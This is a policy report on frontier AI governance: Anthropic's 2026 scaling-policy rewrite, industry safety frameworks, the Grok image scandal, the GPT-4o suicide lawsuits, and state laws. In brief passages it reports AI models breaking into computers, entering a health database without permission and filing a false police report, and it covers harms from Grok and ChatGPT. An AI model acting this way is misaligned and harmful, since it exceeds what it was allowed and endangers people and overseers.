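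### The changes of February 2026

Anthropic broadened the exception to its promise before it dropped the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that from October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, while the May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

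Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards but moved some of the most demanding future ones, including security good enough to stop most government hackers, into the recommendations.

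Anthropic replaced its old promise with one to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay models in two situations, both limited to models that could dramatically speed up research. It currently tests for this by asking whether a model could fit two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic will delay such a model if the company has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will also delay such a model if all its close competitors can make that case and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

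### A model that crosses a threshold too early

Suppose Anthropic is training a model, and tests suggest it could help a well-funded team of experts create a pathogen far worse than COVID-19. The company does not yet have defences that would stop such a team from stealing or jailbreaking the model.

| | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic stops and checks whether the test was too cautious. If the danger is real, it may not resume until the security measures are ready. | Anthropic may continue. |
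| Release | Anthropic waits until the safeguards against misuse are ready too. | Anthropic may release the model with protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons. |
| Who makes the call | Once staff confirm the danger, the pause follows automatically. If the model is already past the threshold, a group including the chief executive and the head of information security considers deleting it. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. |
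| Role of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board must approve any change to the tests or the policy, after consulting the Trust. | Both learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the Risk Report only if Anthropic's case rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. |

Neither of the remaining promises to delay would apply here unless the model could also speed up AI research to the required degree. Anthropic could still choose to wait, as it made explicit in an April 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

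Under both policies, the company's own staff judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. In 2023 they had a strong reason to hope it hadn't, because a finding that the model had crossed it would stop the training.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic relies mainly on the argument about competition, and adds that a company which stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as adding that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

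The company also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of the new policy that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, and it did not think such uncertain evidence could persuade them.

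A company may also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security that can withstand the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

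His worry fits a judgment Anthropic made that same month. On 10 February 2026, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but not to pause. Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy page that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. There is no sign that Anthropic misjudged Opus 4.6, but outsiders had to rely on the company's opinion in a borderline case.

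Karnofsky does credit the old policy with pushing many teams at Anthropic to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched the filters on in May 2025. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, because staff then work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it, whereas an unachievable goal tempts people to reinterpret it.

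### The critics' answer

Critics reply that Anthropic made a promise, people relied on it, and the company then broke it. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company gave the impression of binding itself and is responsible for doing so.

The impression was strong, and Anthropic had encouraged it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused him of not having read the policy, in comments reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling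 Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise at any cost. Habryka thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still be held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz says the company benefited from the promise for more than two years because it made people who worried about AI more willing to support Anthropic or accept that others worked there. He asks why anyone should trust the new commitments, but gives Anthropic credit for changing the policy openly before having to break it.

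Williams and Freund ended up more favourable to the policy than they began. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would ignore when it mattered. But they point out that a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning. They expect much less of a reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway.

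The competition argument is a reasonable defence of dropping an unconditional promise to pause, but a much weaker defence of letting two executives approve a dangerous model and tell the board afterwards. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. This would have been a small burden on the company, whatever its competitors did.

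In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports. No rule forced it to, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as voluntary. The pause counts against the prediction that Anthropic would let nothing short of an obvious disaster interfere with its business. But because the pause is voluntary, the company can end it when it chooses.

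### The Seoul commitments and the twelve frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea, adopting similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their own frameworks and to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", as quoted in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). In extreme cases, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. Anthropic signed, and its 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that last promise. But the commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them, and each company set its own thresholds.

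*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the nonprofit SaferAI, compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. It uses 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each company's score on each criterion comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement, so that readers can check the judgment. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

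The companies did particularly badly at defining how much risk they would accept, where all of them scored below 25%. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as a pause, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

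Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which learned from decades of accidents and failures. An engineer can estimate how often a jet engine will fail, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI-assisted pandemic, so a low score may reflect an immature science more than a careless company. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but argue that companies could do much better without waiting for new methods, because a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 51%.

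Their detailed results suggest that the objection holds for only some criteria. A company that combined everyone's best practices would still score only 28% on analysing risk, as one would expect if the methods do not exist yet. It would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, and steps such as appointing an auditor or stating who can veto a release do not require new science.

A more serious limitation is that Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. A company can gain marks for a strict promise and later abandon it. Karnofsky would probably also dispute the value the researchers place on firm commitments, since he thinks a rigid rule written too early can push a company to do the wrong thing. But a looser rule gives outsiders less to hold the company to, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work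 better as internal tools than for external accountability.

### Documents that came late or never

Companies have also missed deadlines they set for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. In March 2025 it dropped that commitment, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels and that keeping it would "add unnecessary complexity". Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, and noted that its version history did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy of the policy discussed it. By then Anthropic had described some more dangerous capabilities, but it never set out the level 4 safeguards in detail.

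Eight days before that release, Anthropic had also narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required it to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The company said large-scale misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a theft by one of the few employees able to carry one out. That may be correct, but the timing made it look as though the company had weakened the standard in order to meet it.

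Other lapses were minor. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It said the delay had improved the tests and that none of the lapses had put safety at much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them.

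Google and OpenAI have both released models without the documents that should accompany them. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, Google's name for a system card, until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations are plausible, since a trial version or a less capable model may need less scrutiny. But each company decided for itself which releases its promises covered, and people were already using the models.

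### Who can change the rules and who can enforce them

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it does not need the Trust's consent. The Trust has gained some influence over how the company applies the policy. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

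Staff can also report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the Risk Reports in full. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were safe.

Other companies also write and revise their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They point out that unless a company publishes a list of changes with its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat from its commitments. Unusually, OpenAI has a committee that can stop a release its framework would allow, but that committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit.

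Some governments now legally require frameworks, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic addresses such laws in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law.

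Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds, as independent bodies do for food and medicines. They cite Google's finding in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sped up its work on safeguards in response, but it alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do. Independent bodies would face the same ambiguous tests that troubled Anthropic, but they would not lose revenue by concluding that a model was dangerous.

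## Grok and GPT-4o: regulators and courts act after release

Regulators and courts can overrule an AI company, but they usually get involved only after someone complains of harm. This section examines how well that has worked in two cases. xAI's image tool caused public harm within days, and several governments responded within weeks. The harm that families attribute to OpenAI's GPT-4o came to light slowly, and the courts are still dealing with it more than two years after the model's release.

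### The Grok image tool

Grok is an AI model made by xAI, a company Elon Musk founded and ran, which also owned the social network X. (SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February 2026.) In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the network with Grok. They could also reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly underneath. Users were soon asking it to put women and girls in bikinis, transparent clothing, or sexual poses.

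Musk controlled both the model and the network that distributed it, and xAI had no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust. CNN reported that he had complained to staff about restrictions on the image tool, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal. The company had also had a public warning in August 2025, when it launched a video tool with a "spicy" setting and a reporter for The Verge got topless footage of Taylor Swift from it without asking for nudity. Consumer groups then asked federal and state officials to investigate.

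The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million or so that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January, sorted them with the help of an AI model, and scaled up the result to about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group did not examine the original photographs or the users' instructions, so its total may include images of invented people and of people who had agreed. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and estimated that the feature, which was about two weeks old, produced at least 1.8 million in nine days.

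On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to make images with Grok in replies. The British prime minister's office responded that X had simply turned making unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reporters could still get such images from the separate Grok app. X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That treats the user as the only wrongdoer, although Grok made the images and X published them.

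### What the regulators did

| Authority | First formal steps in 2026 | Legal basis | Possible penalty or early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Investigation of X, 12 January | Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain | Investigation of X and xAI, 3 February | Data protection law | Fine of up to 4% of worldwide revenue |
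| European Commission | Order to keep documents, 8 January; formal proceedings, 26 January | Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide revenue |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, 14 January; cease-and-desist letter, 16 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair competition | Lawsuit for civil penalties |
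| India's information technology ministry | Notice to X, 2 January | Information technology law, including X's immunity for users' posts | X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted about 600 accounts, officials said |
| Indonesia | Block on Grok, 10 January | Rules for online platforms | Government lifted the block on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia | Block on Grok, 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act | Government lifted the block after X promised safeguards, 23 January |

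The Asian governments moved fastest because they could block access before settling the legal questions. A block also stops lawful uses, and people can get around it, but it gave X an immediate reason to negotiate. Ofcom and the Commission can impose much larger penalties, but they must first gather evidence and let the company respond. By the end of February, none of the authorities in the table had fined X or xAI over the images. X had changed the tool by then, but it was under pressure from so many directions that nobody can say which of them led to the change. No regulator could retrieve the images that users had already saved or shared.

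The Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did so for Grok. But X did not need the Commission's approval to launch, so the Commission would normally discover a breach of this duty only afterward.

### From Grok to the EU ban

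The Digital Services Act covers X as a platform, but it was poorly suited to a developer offering the same tool in its own app. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, banned certain practices, but not the making of sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not include such a ban. After the Grok episode, the European Parliament and national governments added one.

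The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and according to the Commission, the ban on "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December. Parliament's negotiating position in March had exempted systems with effective safeguards, because people can misuse general image tools that were not built to make such material. Under the ban, authorities can act against the offering of a tool without waiting for thousands of victims. But the ban began to apply eleven months after the scandal, and it covers one kind of harm that everyone could already recognise.

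### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

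The family relies mainly on two branches of law, negligence and strict product liability. For negligence, they have to prove that OpenAI owed Adam reasonable care, that the company failed to take that care, and that the failure caused his death. For strict product liability, they have to prove that the product had a defect in its design or warnings and that the defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. They are seeking damages and an injunction, which is a court order requiring a defendant to do something or stop doing it. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the injunction they seek would include age checks, parental consent for minors and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide.

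The family's allegations about the release are in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed later. The Raines allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. They allege that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to look for ways the model could cause harm.

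The Raines also allege that OpenAI changed the model's instructions five days before the launch. Previously, ChatGPT had to refuse requests for content that promoted self-harm. Under the new instructions, it had to give a distressed user space to talk, suggest support and crisis services, and not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines think this was meant to keep people using the product. It could also have been a sincere attempt to avoid curtly turning away someone in distress, but in that case OpenAI needed to know how the model behaved in conversations that lasted hours.

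### The evidence that OpenAI rushed the tests

The claim about a single week comes from a July 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that staff felt pressure to speed up the tests. The company sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. A member of the preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach.

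But the same person said a week was enough to finish the tests. The team had rehearsed for weeks and had agreed with executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested if the results were alarming. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". The Post did not report that Altman personally overruled anyone, so the Raines will need other evidence that he did. Their lawyers also present Ilya Sutskever's departure as a response to the rushed launch, but the Post noted that he had been absent since Altman's reinstatement six months earlier.

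A larger gap separates this evidence from Adam's death, because the hurried tests were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Another month of those tests might have found nothing about how GPT-4o treated a suicidal teenager. Lawyers in later cases repeat the allegation, as in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but they quote the same employee about the same party.

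The Raines have better evidence about what kind of tests OpenAI ran. They point to figures OpenAI published in August 2025 with the later model GPT-5. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of cases when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but in only 73.5% when the requests were part of longer conversations. Their lawyers infer that before release OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely with single questions, although it had designed it for long conversations. OpenAI may dispute the inference, but on the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

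Outsiders had little chance to notice such a gap at the time, because OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

Some of the family's allegations concern what OpenAI did once the model was in use. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. If that is right, OpenAI had warnings that something was wrong even without better pre-release tests, but it needed someone, or some rule, to act on them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after releasing it, without a court order.

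### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denies that ChatGPT caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer to the suit that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company also cited messages in which he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

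The dispute over causation could decide the case. A jury might find that OpenAI rushed its tests and still reject the claim, because the Raines must connect the rush, or a defect it left in place, to Adam's death. The number of people using ChatGPT makes causation harder to judge. OpenAI reported over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and some people in a group that large will be suicidal whatever a chatbot does. Some may have sought help because ChatGPT told them to, and those conversations don't lead to lawsuits. But a hundred referrals to a helpline are a weak defence if, as the family alleges, ChatGPT also gave Adam practical help with his plans.

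### Where the litigation stands

By early 2026, similar cases were pending in several California counties. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate twelve of them under one judge (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until the court system assigned a trial judge. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* confirms that San Francisco is now handling them.

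The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases in the original request to consolidate. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of those, the families also accuse OpenAI of breaking the California law against aiding suicide. A related case about a murder-suicide, brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, is in federal court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge ruled that a state court suit by Soelberg's mother's estate was not enough reason to dismiss the federal case.

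The number of suits against OpenAI grew sharply in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen new complaints in two days, eight of them from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. With Florida, which sued in June, nine states are now pursuing similar claims in their own courts. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an inquiry. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it called its products safe when it knew they were not. They can win on that claim without proving what caused a particular death. The evidence of hurried testing is also more useful for a deception claim, because it bears directly on whether OpenAI believed its products were safe.

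There seems to be no verdict yet on whether GPT-4o was defective. The plaintiffs have to get past two defences before a jury hears the evidence. One is that a chatbot's words are protected speech, an argument a judge rejected in an earlier case against another company, Character.AI. The other is Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge refused to let social media companies use the law to avoid trial over harm to young users. The law probably offers even less protection to a company whose own model wrote the words.

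A plaintiff who gets past that stage still faces the ordinary difficulties of product liability. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies' lawyers, cites a case in which a federal court dismissed claims about addictive design because New York law requires a physical injury.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

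The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" makes it unusually broad, because a plaintiff can point to a breach of almost any other law and ask a court to stop it. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under it, but they can get an injunction. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

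- letting AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to control

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the right to clean air.

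Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-ins by OpenAI's models. It alleges that AI models also got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

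These nonprofits must first show that they are allowed to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation could meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits could plausibly meet it too.

The nonprofits also need a law that the companies have broken. No statute forbids a company from developing artificial general intelligence or letting a model improve itself. Hacking laws generally punish people who knowingly break in, and OpenAI did not tell its models to do so. The nonprofits could argue that deploying the models became reckless once the company knew what they might do. That argument supports a case over the incidents of 2026 better than it supports a general ban on building stronger models.

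Public nuisance could fill the gap, since it does not depend on a specific statute. California courts have used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but cities and counties brought that case. Private plaintiffs usually have to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's. A state appeals court also refused to revive four school districts' nuisance and negligence claims against technology companies over social media's effects on children, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

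Even a sympathetic judge would hesitate to grant the remedy. The court would have to define which models are too advanced, supervise research at five companies and decide when it was safe to resume, all without technical staff. The companies will say that these choices belong to the legislature, which passed a law on frontier developers in 2025 without banning development. An order would not bind a Chinese developer, or an American one that nobody had sued. A narrower request, such as a ban on testing models that can reach the internet without proper monitoring, would avoid most of these problems, but it would not stop the race that the nonprofits object to.

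The executives' warnings help the nonprofits show that the companies foresaw the danger. But a warning about what a future model might do does not prove that a current one is unlawful, and if courts punish companies for such warnings, their lawyers will tell them to stop giving them. As Bot Mutiny notes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business also face a separate suit accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development, so caution carries legal risks too.

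A request for an injunction may have some effect before a judge rules on it. In September 2026, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued in November. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The motion may not have been the reason, since OpenAI's staff and the public were also putting pressure on the company because of the break-ins.

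### How far damages can deter a release

The economic case for liability is that making a company pay for the harm it does gives it a reason to be careful, without requiring an official to approve each release. Developers of harmless models pay no damages and don't have to wait for approval. A plaintiff can also force a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives answer questions under oath, which a newspaper cannot do. A company may respond long before a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit, although the family considers them superficial.

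This works only if a company expects to pay roughly what its mistakes cost other people. Suppose a release has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H*, the victims have a probability *q* of winning in court, and the company is worth *W*. The company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected payment is *p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *W*. The expected harm is *p* × *H*, which is close to the expected payment if victims usually win and the company can afford to pay.

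A catastrophe can do far more harm than the company responsible can pay for. If a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is only $10 billion, even if the victims are certain to win. If it hopes to make $20 billion from the release, the threat of damages won't stop it. Insurance can solve this only if an insurer is willing to sell it. Platkin LLP writes that Anthropic warned in its November 2026 stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

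Harm spread over many people weakens *q*. Most of the women whose pictures Grok altered would struggle to prove a financial loss large enough to interest a lawyer, and many may not know the images exist. Class actions, state lawsuits and fines can add up small harms that individuals would never sue over. They are less useful when the direct harm comes from a person who used the model. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A company whose model had helped someone make a biological weapon would presumably make the same argument.

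Damages are least effective against irreversible harm. A court can award money for a death, but the money only compensates the survivors, and after a large enough disaster there might be no functioning court to award it. Damages also come late, even for smaller harms. The Raines allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google by one day, but any damages it has to pay will come years later.

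Liability can also make companies too cautious. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A developer could respond with better safeguards, or it could refuse all questions about medicines, including those from people who have no doctor to ask. Developers have some reason to refuse too much, because they pay for the harm their models do but don't collect the full value of the good.

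The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using damages to hold developers accountable for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a limited harm that could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster the company had risked. Developers would also have to carry insurance. The July break-ins are the kind of near miss he has in mind. But a jury would have to calculate damages for a catastrophe that did not happen, using probabilities on which experts disagree by orders of magnitude.

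## Laws in force in California, New York, Illinois, the EU and China

A statute can set duties that apply before a release, whereas damages come only after the harm, if at all. California's law on frontier models has applied since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. China has had rules since 2023 and is the only one of the five that makes a company wait for officials before it opens a model to the public. In 2024, California came close to enacting a law that would have forbidden some releases outright.

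### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, the developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer also had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

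The bill's strongest clause would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have barred them from using such a model for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not have kept a dangerous model unreleased and let its own programmers work with it.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first, without needing a licence, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court and sought an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would also have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation.

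Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do.

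His complaint about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, the law he signed a year later, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. SB 53 differs much more from the vetoed bill in what it requires of those companies. It omits the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement, the state board that would have overseen the rules, and the checks that cloud companies would have had to make on customers renting enough computing power to train a frontier model.

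Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 also does not require the outside audits included in earlier proposals. One draft would have required them starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said this delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements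 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### What the three state laws require

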